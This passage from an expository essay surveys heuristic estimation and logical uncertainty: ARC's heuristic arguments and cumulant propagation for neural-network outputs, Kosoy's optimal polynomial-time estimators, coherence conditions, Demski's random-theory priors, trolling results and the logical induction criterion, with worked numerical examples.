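The estimate can be wrong even though it gives a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to *chance*, which the probability measures, from uncertainty due to *defeasibility*, the possibility that someone will point out a connection nobody had noticed. The probability leaves out this second kind, which accounts for nearly all the remaining doubt about Antihydra.

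Revisions are usually much smaller. For fourth powers, a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴, the same method gives a 2.8% chance that any solution exists. Checking the case a = 6 lowers it to 2.3%, and noting that a solution with a common factor implies a smaller solution lowers it to 1.4%. Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more concentrated towards the lower end of their range, which raises the chance to 1.7%, and their remainders when divided by 5 raise it further to 2.2%. There is in fact no solution, and checking more small cases soon makes the estimated chance of one tiny.

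The method has also beaten a great mathematician. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions, whereas the estimate gives infinitely many, very thinly spread. In 1988 Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong, and the smallest solution turned out to be

95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled a list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because they were judging their own arguments. Since the conjectures are still unsolved, the figure also doesn't measure how often such arguments are right.

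### Arguments chosen to mislead

Unlike a valid proof, a valid heuristic argument can move an estimate further from the truth. Suppose that A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and that we know nothing else about them. We estimate that A + B + C is 0. If someone proves that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error has grown from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which facts to reveal can therefore mislead the estimator without saying anything false, for example by revealing only the positive terms in a sum of a million such terms.

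Christiano and colleagues show that the obvious remedies fail. Considering more arguments may not help. For some infinite sums with a finite total, an advocate can push the estimate as high as she likes by revealing positive terms, and her opponent can then push it as low as he likes by revealing negative ones. Letting the two sides take turns doesn't help either. If a third of the terms carry a factor of 2 and the rest a factor of −1, each term the advocate reveals moves the estimate further than her opponent's reply, so the estimate climbs without limit although the sum is finite. They also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1 but whose estimate the two sides can drive back and forth forever.

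They reply that an estimate is still a reasonable belief given the arguments, as long as nobody selected those arguments to mislead. Someone who suspects such selection should also reason about the person supplying the arguments and ask why no stronger one turned up, but the kind of estimator they describe doesn't do this. They also think the problem is confined to badly behaved quantities like these infinite sums, and concede that the whole project would be in question if it affected quantities in general. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center also hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make a conclusion robust.

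These replies seem adequate for an agent that does its own searching. They help much less when a rival owns the program and also supplies the commentary on it. An agent in that position would be wise to insist on proofs.

### From arguments to algorithms

Christiano and his co-authors belonged to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that wants to estimate how often an AI system will fail in ways too rare for testing to catch. Their best candidate for an estimator in 2022 was *cumulant propagation*. It works through a calculation made of additions and multiplications, estimating at each step the new value's average and how it varies together with earlier values, in pairs, triples and larger groups. Arguments determine which groups it tracks, and it sets the rest to zero.

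Setting them to zero can lead to nonsense. Let X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the covariance of X with Y is 0.9, as is that of Y with Z. If the algorithm isn't tracking X with Z, it fills in 0, and its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

A square can't have a negative average. X and Z are both strongly correlated with Y, so they must also be correlated with each other. The natural guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the answer 0.42. There are ways to make such corrections for pairs of variables, but Christiano and colleagues knew of no fast method for larger groups.

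*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further condition, that an estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. If it can predict that its estimates of some kind of quantity will be too low, it should already have raised them.

According to *ARC progress update*, ARC turned in 2025 to the more concrete goal of estimating neural network outputs better than random sampling does. Sampling means running a program on many random inputs and averaging the results. It requires no understanding of the code, so it works just as well on deliberately scrambled code. But it is slow for rare events, since an output that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million runs. ARC conjectures that wherever sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the program's structure can do at least as well. *Low probability estimation*,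 a talk on this research, calls this the matching sampling principle.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes tests of methods for estimating the average output of networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units each. Versions of cumulant propagation beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Their advantage was even larger for rare outputs.

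Random weights are the easiest case for a method that presumes independence, because they are drawn without structure. Training adds structure, and finding it is the harder part of the problem. ARC acknowledges this in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which compares its result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, with a much harder inductive step still to come.

### The best estimate for the computing time

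ARC judges an estimate by the arguments behind it, whereas Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, judges it by its accuracy compared with any other estimate an agent could have computed in the same time.

Kosoy begins with a car whose number plate is 7614829. A friend bets you at ten to one that the number isn't prime. A whole number near x has a probability of about 1/ln x of being prime, which is 0.063 here. You can see that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 24% (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%). The bet is worth taking because this is above 1/11, the break-even probability at ten to one. In fact, the number is 271 × 28099, so you lose the bet.

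Was 24% a good estimate? For a single number the question has no exact answer, since some very fast program ignores its input and prints "not prime", and it happens to be right. So Kosoy considers a whole family of questions. For each size k there is a probability distribution over inputs x, and each x has a correct answer χ(x), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimator P is a program that returns a number for each x, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of k. It is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every rival program Q with the same kind of time limit,

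E[(P(x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over inputs of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k. In other words, no fast program has a noticeably smaller average squared error.

Squared error is the right penalty because it rewards honest probabilities. If the answer is yes with frequency p and an estimator always returns s, its average squared error is

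p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = p(1 − p) + (s − p)²,

which is smallest when s = p.

On this definition, one half can be the best possible estimate even when the code and the input determine the answer. If one-way functions exist, there are some for which no fast program that sees the output can guess a certain bit of the input noticeably better than chance. A fast program that has to estimate the probability that this bit is 1 therefore can't do noticeably better than always answering one half.

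Kosoy proves that these estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under suitable conditions, questions given an estimate of about 30% have the answer yes about 30% of the time. If two questions can't both have the answer yes, the estimate that either does is the sum of their estimates. The estimate that both do is the product if the questions are independent, meaning that no fast program could use the answer to one to help answer the other. This proves one version of the presumption of independence, but only for questions that someone has shown to be independent in this sense.

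It is hard to give an example of an optimal estimator, because one must prove that no fast program does better, and such proofs are rare. It is easier to show that optimal estimators exist, and Kosoy does so for problems where one can quickly generate random examples together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator tries every short program on the examples and uses the one with the smallest error. It is optimal in a somewhat weaker sense, and its search is as impractical as the algorithm for the Benford test.

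The definition suits questions that can be settled in a known amount of time. A bet on the number plate qualifies because anyone can test the number directly. The perfect-number search has no such time limit, and Kosoy thinks it is much less clear that "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability.

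## Assigning consistent probabilities to claims about programs

Kosoy's estimators handle one family of questions at a time, and they leave out questions like whether the perfect-number search ever halts. Logicians have tried to find a single assignment of probabilities to every sentence of a formal language, including every claim about every program. Most began by asking what would make such probabilities consistent.

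### Coherence

Choose a formal theory T that can describe any program and prove the result of any run that ends. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is strong enough, because numbers can encode programs and the records of their runs. An assignment P gives every sentence a probability between 0 and 1. It is *coherent* if

P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ,

P(φ) = 0 whenever T refutes φ, and

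P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The condition on refutable sentences follows from the other two. If T refutes φ, then "not φ" and "φ or not φ" are both theorems, so 1 = P(φ) + 1, and therefore P(φ) = 0.

A coherent assignment can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues explain in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that the logician Haim Gaifman proved in 1964 that every coherent assignment is a weighted mixture of consistent ways of making every sentence true or false. If T can't settle whether the perfect-number search halts, the mixture may include some ways in which it halts and others in which it doesn't. But if a program does halt, all of them give it the same output.

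No program can compute a coherent assignment. If one could, we could use it to write another program, the inverter, that computes P("the inverter prints yes"), then prints "no" if the value is above one half and "yes" otherwise. The inverter always halts, so T proves what it prints. Coherence then requires the value to be 1 if the inverter prints "yes" and 0 if it prints "no", but the value is at most one half in the first case and above one half in the second.

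Running the programs doesn't solve this problem. A computable assignment must return a number for every sentence, including claims about programs that run forever, and no general test can identify those programs. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses the logicians' term for this obstacle, describing the provable and refutable sentences as "recursively inseparable", which means that no program that always gives an answer can put all the provable sentences in one group and all the refutable ones in another.

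### Why coherence in the limit is too weak

A program can still produce a sequence of estimates P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ), … for each sentence φ, and these can approach a coherent assignment. But a condition on the limit doesn't constrain the estimates at any particular stage.

A method for assigning probabilities can converge to the right values and still be inconsistent along the way. *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, illustrates this with a program prg that takes a number as input. The claims prg(7) = 0 and prg(7) = 1 can't both be true, but a method could give both of them 100% until prg(7) finishes running, then switch to the right values. Until then, anyone who used those probabilities as betting odds would pay a dollar for a ticket on each claim, although at most one of the tickets can win a dollar.

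It doesn't help to require that, by stage n, the method give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols. Writing out the run of prg(7) may take more than n symbols, and until n is large enough, the method could give any probabilities to claims about prg(7)'s output.

### Hacking's and Gaifman's repairs

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a reasoner's probabilities need only respect the implications it has recognised. If A implies B, the reasoner must keep P(A) ≤ P(B) only once it has proved the implication. A reasoner that hasn't derived the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi from the axioms may therefore give "even" a probability of one half. But if it knows that the digit is either even or odd and not both, its probabilities for "even" and "odd" must add up to 1.

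This fits how people treat theorems they haven't proved yet, but it is too permissive, since the reasoner could just as well assign 99% to "even" for no reason. Garrabrant and colleagues object that the approach leaves open how to assign probabilities before the reasoner has proved the implication, which was the original problem.

Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 and proposed requiring coherence only within a limited set of sentences. For the onlooker, the set might contain "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on up to 9, plus any combinations she can form with "and", "or" and "not". The set leaves out the calculation that would determine the digit, so she can coherently assign one tenth to each digit, which makes the probability of an even digit one half.

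An agent who keeps her probabilities coherent only within a limited set of claims has trouble choosing the set. Suppose she is unsure of one digit of a program's output. If she includes the steps of the calculation and the rules that link each step to the next, coherence forces the probability of each possible digit to 0 or 1. If she leaves them out, coherence allows any ten probabilities that add up to 1, not just one tenth for each digit.

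### Demski's random theories

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) defines a procedure that generates the probabilities. It draws sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keeps a sentence only if it is consistent with the axioms and with everything kept so far. Every sentence is eventually drawn, so if the procedure ran forever, then for every sentence it would keep either that sentence or its negation. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the procedure keeps it.

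A toy language has only four sentences: prg(7) = 0, prg(7) = 1, and the denial of each. Each draw produces one of these sentences, with probability 1/3 for each plain claim and 1/6 for each of the longer denials. The only rule is that prg(7) can't equal both 0 and 1.

The claim prg(7) = 0 can get in by being the first sentence drawn, which has probability 1/3. It can also get in if the denial of prg(7) = 1 comes first, with probability 1/6, and prg(7) = 0 then comes up before its own denial. Since it is twice as likely as its denial on any draw, that happens two times out of three. So

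P(prg(7) = 0) = 1/3 + 1/6 × 2/3 = 4/9.

By symmetry, prg(7) = 1 also gets probability 4/9, which leaves 1/9 for the case where prg(7) is neither 0 nor 1. If we add an axiom that prg(7) is either 0 or 1, the same calculation gives each claim probability 1/2. The two claims can never both have probability 1.

In the full language, the procedure would have to check each sentence for consistency with all the axioms, and no program can always do that. A computable version looks for contradictions up to some length, then starts again with a higher limit. Suppose prg(7) prints 0 after a trillion steps. The probability of prg(7) = 0 can stay near 4/9 until the limit is high enough to cover the whole run, and then it jumps to 1.

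The procedure learns general rules. A sentence like "prg(x) = 0 for every x" is short, so it has a fair chance of coming up early, and it then determines the output for every input. Suppose the rule starts with a probability of one in a thousand, and that without it each output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After twenty outputs of 0, the odds in favour of the rule are 2²⁰ to 999, or about a thousand to one.

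Demski's procedure does much worse with frequencies. One of the properties of a good assignment listed in Hahn's workshop report is that a reasoner who learns that 90% of a long series of statements are true should give each a probability of about 0.9, unless it knows more about that one. Demski's procedure fails this test, as does a related proposal by Marcus Hutter. A claim about a single case and its denial are both consistent with the 90% figure, so the procedure keeps whichever comes up first. With the toy weights, the claim gets a probability of two thirds whether the figure is 90% or 10%.

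### Coherence for patterns

*Inductive Coherence* puts conditions on patterns of sentences, so that a method has to notice connections before it can prove them. A list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … is *quickly computable* if a machine can write out the nth one within a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The main condition is that

Pₙ(φₙ) + Pₙ(ψₙ) + Pₙ(χₙ) → 1

for any three quickly computable lists such that, for each n, T proves that exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is true. Two lesser conditions require that the probability of a plain contradiction tend to 0, and that Pₙ(φₙ) settle down if each sentence in the list provably implies the next.

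The main condition applies to the claims that prg(n) is 0, that it is 1, and that it is neither. Their probabilities at stage n must approach a total of 1 as n grows, however long prg(n) takes to run. So for large n, the method can't give 100% to both outputs. It could still do so for n = 7, because a finite number of exceptions doesn't affect a limit.

The condition also applies to theorems with very long proofs. Let every φₙ be a theorem, and let every ψₙ and χₙ be the contradiction 0 = 1. Then exactly one of the three is true for each n, and the probability of the contradiction tends to 0, so Pₙ(φₙ) must tend to 1. If a fast rule generates a sequence of true claims about programs, an inductively coherent method will therefore assign them probabilities that tend to 1, even if the lengths of their proofs grow much faster than n.

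Garrabrant and colleagues show that such a method exists by modifying Demski's procedure to draw random programs instead of single sentences. The modified procedure accepts or rejects all the claims in a program's output together. A short program can write out an infinite pattern, so the procedure can accept the whole pattern after one lucky draw. The method is far from practical because the computation at each stage can grow exponentially or faster.

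Inductive coherence doesn't solve the problem of frequencies. A sensible reasoner would give about 10% to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7, but inductive coherence doesn't guarantee this. It requires only that the probabilities of the ten possible digits approach a total of 1, and a method could meet that requirement by assigning 91% to one digit and 1% to each of the others.

### Properties that exclude one another

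MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, quotes Kurt Gödel's example of the claim that, for each n, at least one digit of pi between the nth and the n²th is not 0. Gödel thought the claim's probability converges towards 1 as one checks larger n. George Boolos doubted whether it makes sense to ask at which n the probability would pass 0.999. If we treat the digits as random, the probability passes 0.999 at a very small n. After checking up to n = 10, the chance of a later exception is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

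A reasoner has *Gaifman inductivity* if its belief in every true claim of this kind approaches certainty as it sees more cases. This requirement conflicts with others that seem equally modest.

Two kinds of claim matter here, and both involve a test that a program can carry out. A Π₁ claim is that every number passes the test. "This program never halts" is Π₁ because it means that the program is still running after any number of steps. A Π₂ claim is that for every number x there is a number y such that the pair (x, y) passes the test. "This program halts on every input" is Π₂ because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped.

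In 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that if a computable method converges to certainty on true Π₁ claims and has some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ claims. MIRI released their report in December 2014.

Self-reference again shows how this can happen. Let S be the Π₂ sentence "after every stage there is a later stage at which the estimate for S is below one in a million". If S were false, there would be a stage n after which the estimate never fell below one in a million. This statement about stage n would be a true Π₁ claim, so its probability would approach 1. But it contradicts S, so by coherence the estimate for S would approach 0 and fall below one in a million after stage n, contrary to the choice of n. So S must be true, and the estimate falls below one in a million infinitely often. If the estimate converges,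 its limit is therefore at most one in a million, and the reasoner ends up almost certain that a true sentence is false. Replacing "a million" with "a googol" makes the error far worse without making the sentence longer.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore conclude in *Logical Induction* that no method can be computable, coherent in the limit and Gaifman inductive. Even a very weak form of coherence is impossible if the method must also be *non-dogmatic*, meaning that it never gets stuck at 0 or 1 on a sentence that nobody can prove or refute. Hutter's proposal keeps Gaifman inductivity, but no program can even approximate the proposal. Logical inductors give up Gaifman inductivity, so however long the perfect-number search runs, their probability that it never halts might not approach 1. Of the three properties, Gaifman inductivity seems the least harmful to lose, since the axioms may not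 settle whether the search halts.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers a stronger requirement, the *Gaifman condition*, under which the probability of "some x has the property" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. Together with coherence, this removes all uncertainty about arithmetic. A claim that a finite calculation can settle already has probability 0 or 1. The probability that some number passes such a test is then a limit of 0s and 1s, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The same argument applies to each further "for every" or "there is", so every arithmetical truth has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths, so no formula can define these probabilities,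 and therefore no program can compute them.

Without the Gaifman condition, there are coherent assignments that a program can approach in the limit. But Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can approach one from a known side, through either lower bounds that rise to the true value or upper bounds that fall to it. Someone using the estimates therefore never learns how far off they are, or even in which direction. Mercier and colleagues consider such an assignment useless in practice. Inductive coherence solves only part of this problem, because it constrains the estimates for whole patterns before any proof arrives, without specifying how soon. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring only that a reasoner who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B, which is close to Hacking's idea.

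### Trolling

Insisting on proofs doesn't fully protect an agent from a troll, a rival who chooses which truths to reveal. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows how far a choice of true theorems can move a reasoner who applies Bayes' theorem to each new proof. The result assumes that a program can compute the reasoner's probabilities, that they follow the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not", and that no theorem has probability 0.

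Let x be a claim the reasoner has not settled and gives probability one half, such as that a certain program halts. The troll needs a theorem y to which the reasoner would give probability at most one half if it assumed x. It can get one from a program called an inverter. The inverter computes the reasoner's probability, given x, that the inverter prints "yes", then prints "yes" if this probability is below one half and "no" otherwise. The troll lets y be "the inverter prints yes" or its denial, whichever is true.

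Now the troll proves "x implies y", which is true because y is. The reasoner rules out the cases in which x is true and y is false. These made up at least half the probability of x, while all the cases in which x is false remain. So the odds on x fall by at least half, from 1:1 to 1:2 or lower. Ten theorems of this kind bring them down to 1:1,024 or lower. The troll can raise the odds by doing the same to "not x", and can keep moving them up and down as long as x is neither proved nor disproved.

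Something similar happens to human mathematicians. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski theorem). Learning this may make someone less confident in the axiom. An agent could also mislead itself without any troll, by coming across proofs in an unlucky order.

One diagnosis is that the reasoner ignores why it saw this theorem and not another. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way of accounting for that. His method uses Demski's random draws, but checks consistency only by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can always do. It treats the order of the draws as the order in which proofs will arrive. When the reasoner sees a proof of y, it updates on "y came next" instead of "y is true".

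As long as x is undecided, either x or "not x" could be drawn next. The probability of x therefore can't fall below the chance of drawing x on a single draw, or rise above 1 minus the chance of drawing "not x". With the toy weights, the probability of prg(7) = 0 would stay between 1/3 and 5/6 until a proof settled it. The probabilities also converge, and their limit depends only on which sentences eventually get proofs, not on the order of the proofs.

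The lower limit on a claim's probability protects short claims better than long ones. If each extra symbol halves a sentence's chance of being drawn, the limit for a 60-symbol claim is about 10⁻¹⁸, so a patient troll may still be able to push the claim's probability very low for a while. Eisenstat's method also has the same problem with frequencies as Demski's, because it draws sentences in the same way. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* ranks logical induction above Eisenstat's method. Logical induction is also untrollable, though it isn't exactly Bayesian.

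### When computing further doesn't pay

An agent may have good reason not to calculate an answer even when it can. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. A logically omniscient reasoner would already know the digit, but the bettor would have to compute it, which might cost more than the prize. If the prize is $10, a guess is worth $1 on average and a correct calculation is worth $10, so she should pay for the calculation only if it costs less than $9. Savage asked for a theory that takes such costs into account.

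Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass study games in which players pay for computation. In one example, a player bets on whether a large number is prime. She can guess, winning a large sum if she is right and losing the same sum if she is wrong, or she can pass and collect a small payment. Suppose the large sum is $100, the small payment is $1, and a coin toss decided whether she was given a prime. Guessing then earns her nothing on average, so she does better to pass. Running a test that settles the question earns her $100 minus the cost of the test, which is better than passing only if the test costs less than $99.

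Simple background knowledge can make a primality test nearly pointless. If someone picked the number at random from all thousand-digit numbers, it has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being prime. If a correct answer pays $100, answering "not prime" without testing is worth more than $99.90 on average, so a test would add less than ten cents.

To decide whether a calculation is worth doing, an agent must first estimate what it would gain, and that estimate also takes calculation. MacFie avoids this regress by fixing a computational budget and asking which method gives the best probabilities within it, assuming an outside analyst can work out the answer. This gives a standard for judging agents, but an agent facing a bet has no such analyst to consult. It has to stop the regress with some crude rule, such as never spending more than a hundredth of the stake on deciding whether to compute.

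## Logical induction: learning to forecast computations before they finish

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a single condition on betting that implies coherence in the limit, the learning of patterns, and sensible frequencies. A reasoner posts prices at which anyone may bet on mathematical claims. The condition is that no fast betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices meet this condition.

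Logical induction adapts an argument for the laws of probability that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti published in the 1930s. If someone's betting odds break those laws, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which she loses money whatever happens. In mathematics this standard is too strict, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the bettor hasn't proved can take her money, so only a logically omniscient bettor would be safe. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore consider only bookmakers whose computing time is limited.

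### The market

Logical induction divides time into days, and a *deductive process* produces a list of theorems that grows from day to day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. If the shortest proof of prg(7) = 0 is a record of a trillion-step run, the theorem won't appear for at least a trillion days.

Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of the formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents for the sentence "prg(7) = 0" means the reasoner assigns it a probability of 70%. Anyone may buy or sell at the posted price. A seller receives the price at once and owes $1 if the sentence is true.

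A *trader* is a program that computes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders may depend on all prices up to and including day n's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can change the number of shares only slightly. For example, a trader may order 10 × (0.5 − p) shares of a sentence with price p, buying when p is below 0.5 and selling when it is above. It may not switch from buying a whole share to selling one as p crosses 0.5, because its order would then jump.

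Shares also need a value before their sentences are settled. A world is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence true or false, consistently with the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes every theorem published by day n true. In each plausible world, a trader's holdings, including its cash and debts, have a definite value. The trader *exploits* the prices if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* is that no trader exploits the prices.

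### Two overpriced outputs

Suppose the reasoner prices both prg(7) = 0 and prg(7) = 1 at 70 cents. A trader sells one share of each and receives $1.40. Until the deductive process rules out both claims being true, there is a plausible world in which the trader owes $2 and is down 60 cents. After that, the trader owes at most $1, so it gains at least 40 cents without using any information about what prg does.

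A gain of 40 cents isn't unlimited, so this one mistake doesn't violate the criterion. But suppose the reasoner keeps making it, and for infinitely many n prices both prg(n) = 0 and prg(n) = 1 at 70 cents on day n. The trader sells one pair, waits until the deductive process rules out the double outcome, and then sells the next overpriced pair it finds. Since it never has more than one unsettled pair, it is never more than 60 cents down. Each settled pair adds at least 40 cents, so after a thousand pairs it has made at least $400, and its profit has no limit. A logical inductor can therefore make this mistake only finitely many times. (To keep its orders continuous, the trader sells only a fraction of a share when the two prices add up to slightly more than $1.)

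A similar trader forces the price of each sentence to settle. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, the trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining more than 20 cents each time. So a troll can't push an inductor's belief up and down forever by any fixed amount. The prices also approach a coherent assignment, though Demski's procedure already had this property.

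### Finding the prices

The market must post prices that no fast trader can beat, even though there are infinitely many traders and they react to the prices. The construction starts with one trader and one sentence. If the trader orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares at a price of p dollars, it orders none at 60 cents. Some traders buy or sell at every price, but buying at $1 can't make a profit, and neither can selling at $0.

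With many sentences, changing one price may change the orders for the others. Garrabrant and colleagues adjust all the prices together. If V(φ) is the present price of φ, and T(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader orders at present prices, the adjusted price is

max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))).

The adjustment raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, while keeping prices between 0 and 1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't gain in any world. A program may be unable to find the exact list, but it can search through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits the total gain over all days to $1.

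The remaining step combines all the traders into one, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. A program can list every trader by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit and cancelling the orders of any program that overruns. The firm runs the kth trader on the list from day k onwards, once with a budget of $1, once with $2, and so on. For a budget of b dollars, the firm scales down the trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. The firm then adds up the orders from all these versions, giving those of the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The firm can therefore lose at most $2, which is the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b.

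Suppose that the kth trader exploited the prices. Its losses would have a limit, so some budget b would be large enough never to restrict it. The firm would then receive a fixed fraction of unlimited winnings and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its winnings would also be unlimited. But the reasoner has chosen prices that keep the firm's total gain to $1 or less. So no trader exploits the prices.

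The method works because the reasoner has far more computing time than any trader and can work out how every trader on the list so far would respond to any prices before it posts them. It doesn't need to know what the sentences mean. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the deductive process could refer to sentences only by number, reporting that "#92305 or #19666 is true", and the algorithm would still learn arithmetic.

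### Forecasts in a timely manner

Most of the theorems concern a quickly computable list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … and the price Pₙ(φₙ) of the nth sentence on day n. An inductor assigns the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃, … to the list *in a timely manner* if

Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ → 0.

In other words, for any margin of error there is a day N after which the price of φₙ on day n is always within that margin. The deductive process may not settle φₙ until day 2ⁿ or much later. Matching sentence n to day n is only a convention. The list φ₁, φ₄, φ₉, … is also quickly computable, so the same theorems apply to the n²th sentence on day n.

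*Provability induction* states that if every φₙ is a theorem, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 1, and if the axioms refute every φₙ, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 0. Suppose that prg prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but that there is no general proof of this. Each claim "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by the record of the run, so for large enough n, the inductor gives the claim a probability near 1 by day n. If prg(100) takes 2¹⁰⁰ days to settle, and the inductor has learned the pattern by day 100, it is about 10³⁰ days ahead of the deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting new ones.

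Inductive coherence, the earlier condition on patterns, also guarantees this, but a logical inductor learns a wider range of relations. If prg prints 0 whenever a helper program fails, the inductor learns to make "prg(n) = 0" at least as probable as "the helper fails on n", within a margin that shrinks to zero. If exactly three claims out of every seven are true, it learns to make the seven probabilities add up to about 3, even when it can't tell which three are true.

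*Preemptive learning* rules out a predictable delay. Let Hₙ be the highest price that φₙ reaches on or after day n. Then

lim inf Pₙ(φₙ) = lim inf Hₙ,

where the lim inf of a sequence is the highest level that it eventually stays above, give or take any small margin. So if every φₙ sooner or later reaches a price of 10 cents, its price on day n must itself be at least about 10 cents once n is large. Otherwise a trader could keep buying at 5 cents and waiting to sell at 10. A matching statement holds for prices that later fall.

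### Digits that look random

Often no pattern gives a confident answer. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of claims of the form "the Ack(n,n)th digit of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that nobody could write out the digits of Ack(4,4). Each claim is short and is either true or false, but even for small n nobody can work out which.

The inductor should give these claims about 10% if no fast rule can pick out digits that are more or less likely than usual to be 7. To make this precise, let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false, assuming the axioms settle every φᵢ. Let a fast rule give each φᵢ a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. The rule may use the inductor's own prices, as long as it does so continuously. The list is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, for every such rule,

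(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

In that case Pₙ(φₙ) → p, a guarantee that Demski's procedure and inductive coherence both lacked. If the inductor kept pricing the claims below p by some fixed amount, a trader could buy them and profit in the long run, because the shares would pay out with frequency p. So if the Ackermann digits of pi are pseudorandom, the inductor's probability that the nth of them is a 7 approaches 10%. Nobody has proved that these digits are pseudorandom, but if a fast rule did predict them better than chance, traders could use it, and the inductor's prices would come to reflect it.

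### Right probabilities with a bad record

People usually judge a forecaster by her calibration. If she is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims to which she gives 80% turn out to be true. *Recurring calibration* gives a version of this for inductors. Let cᵢ be 1 if a < Pᵢ(φᵢ) < b and 0 otherwise, and suppose infinitely many prices fall in that range. (The exact theorem lets cᵢ change smoothly near a and b.) The share of true claims among those in the range is

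(c₁t₁ + … + cₙtₙ) / (c₁ + … + cₙ).

If this share converges, its limit lies between a and b. Otherwise, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range infinitely often.

An example shows why the theorem can't promise more. Claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the claims in the kth block are true if the Ack(k,k)th digit of pi is even, and all are false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each claim a probability of 50%. If the block of a billion claims is true, at least 90% of all the claims so far are true, because the earlier blocks contain only about 111 million. If the next block, of ten billion, is false, the share of true claims falls to 10% or less. Someone checking the record at the end of either block would conclude that the forecaster was badly calibrated, although 50% was the best forecast for every claim.

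A fairer test would count only claims spaced far enough apart that each is settled before the next comes up. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's average error on such a selection goes to zero if a fast rule makes the selection and can work out the earlier answers in time. They also prove that the inductor's probabilities for the block claims approach 50% if the digits are pseudorandom. Their definition of pseudorandom is looser than the usual one because it covers only rules that put limited weight on claims awaiting settlement.

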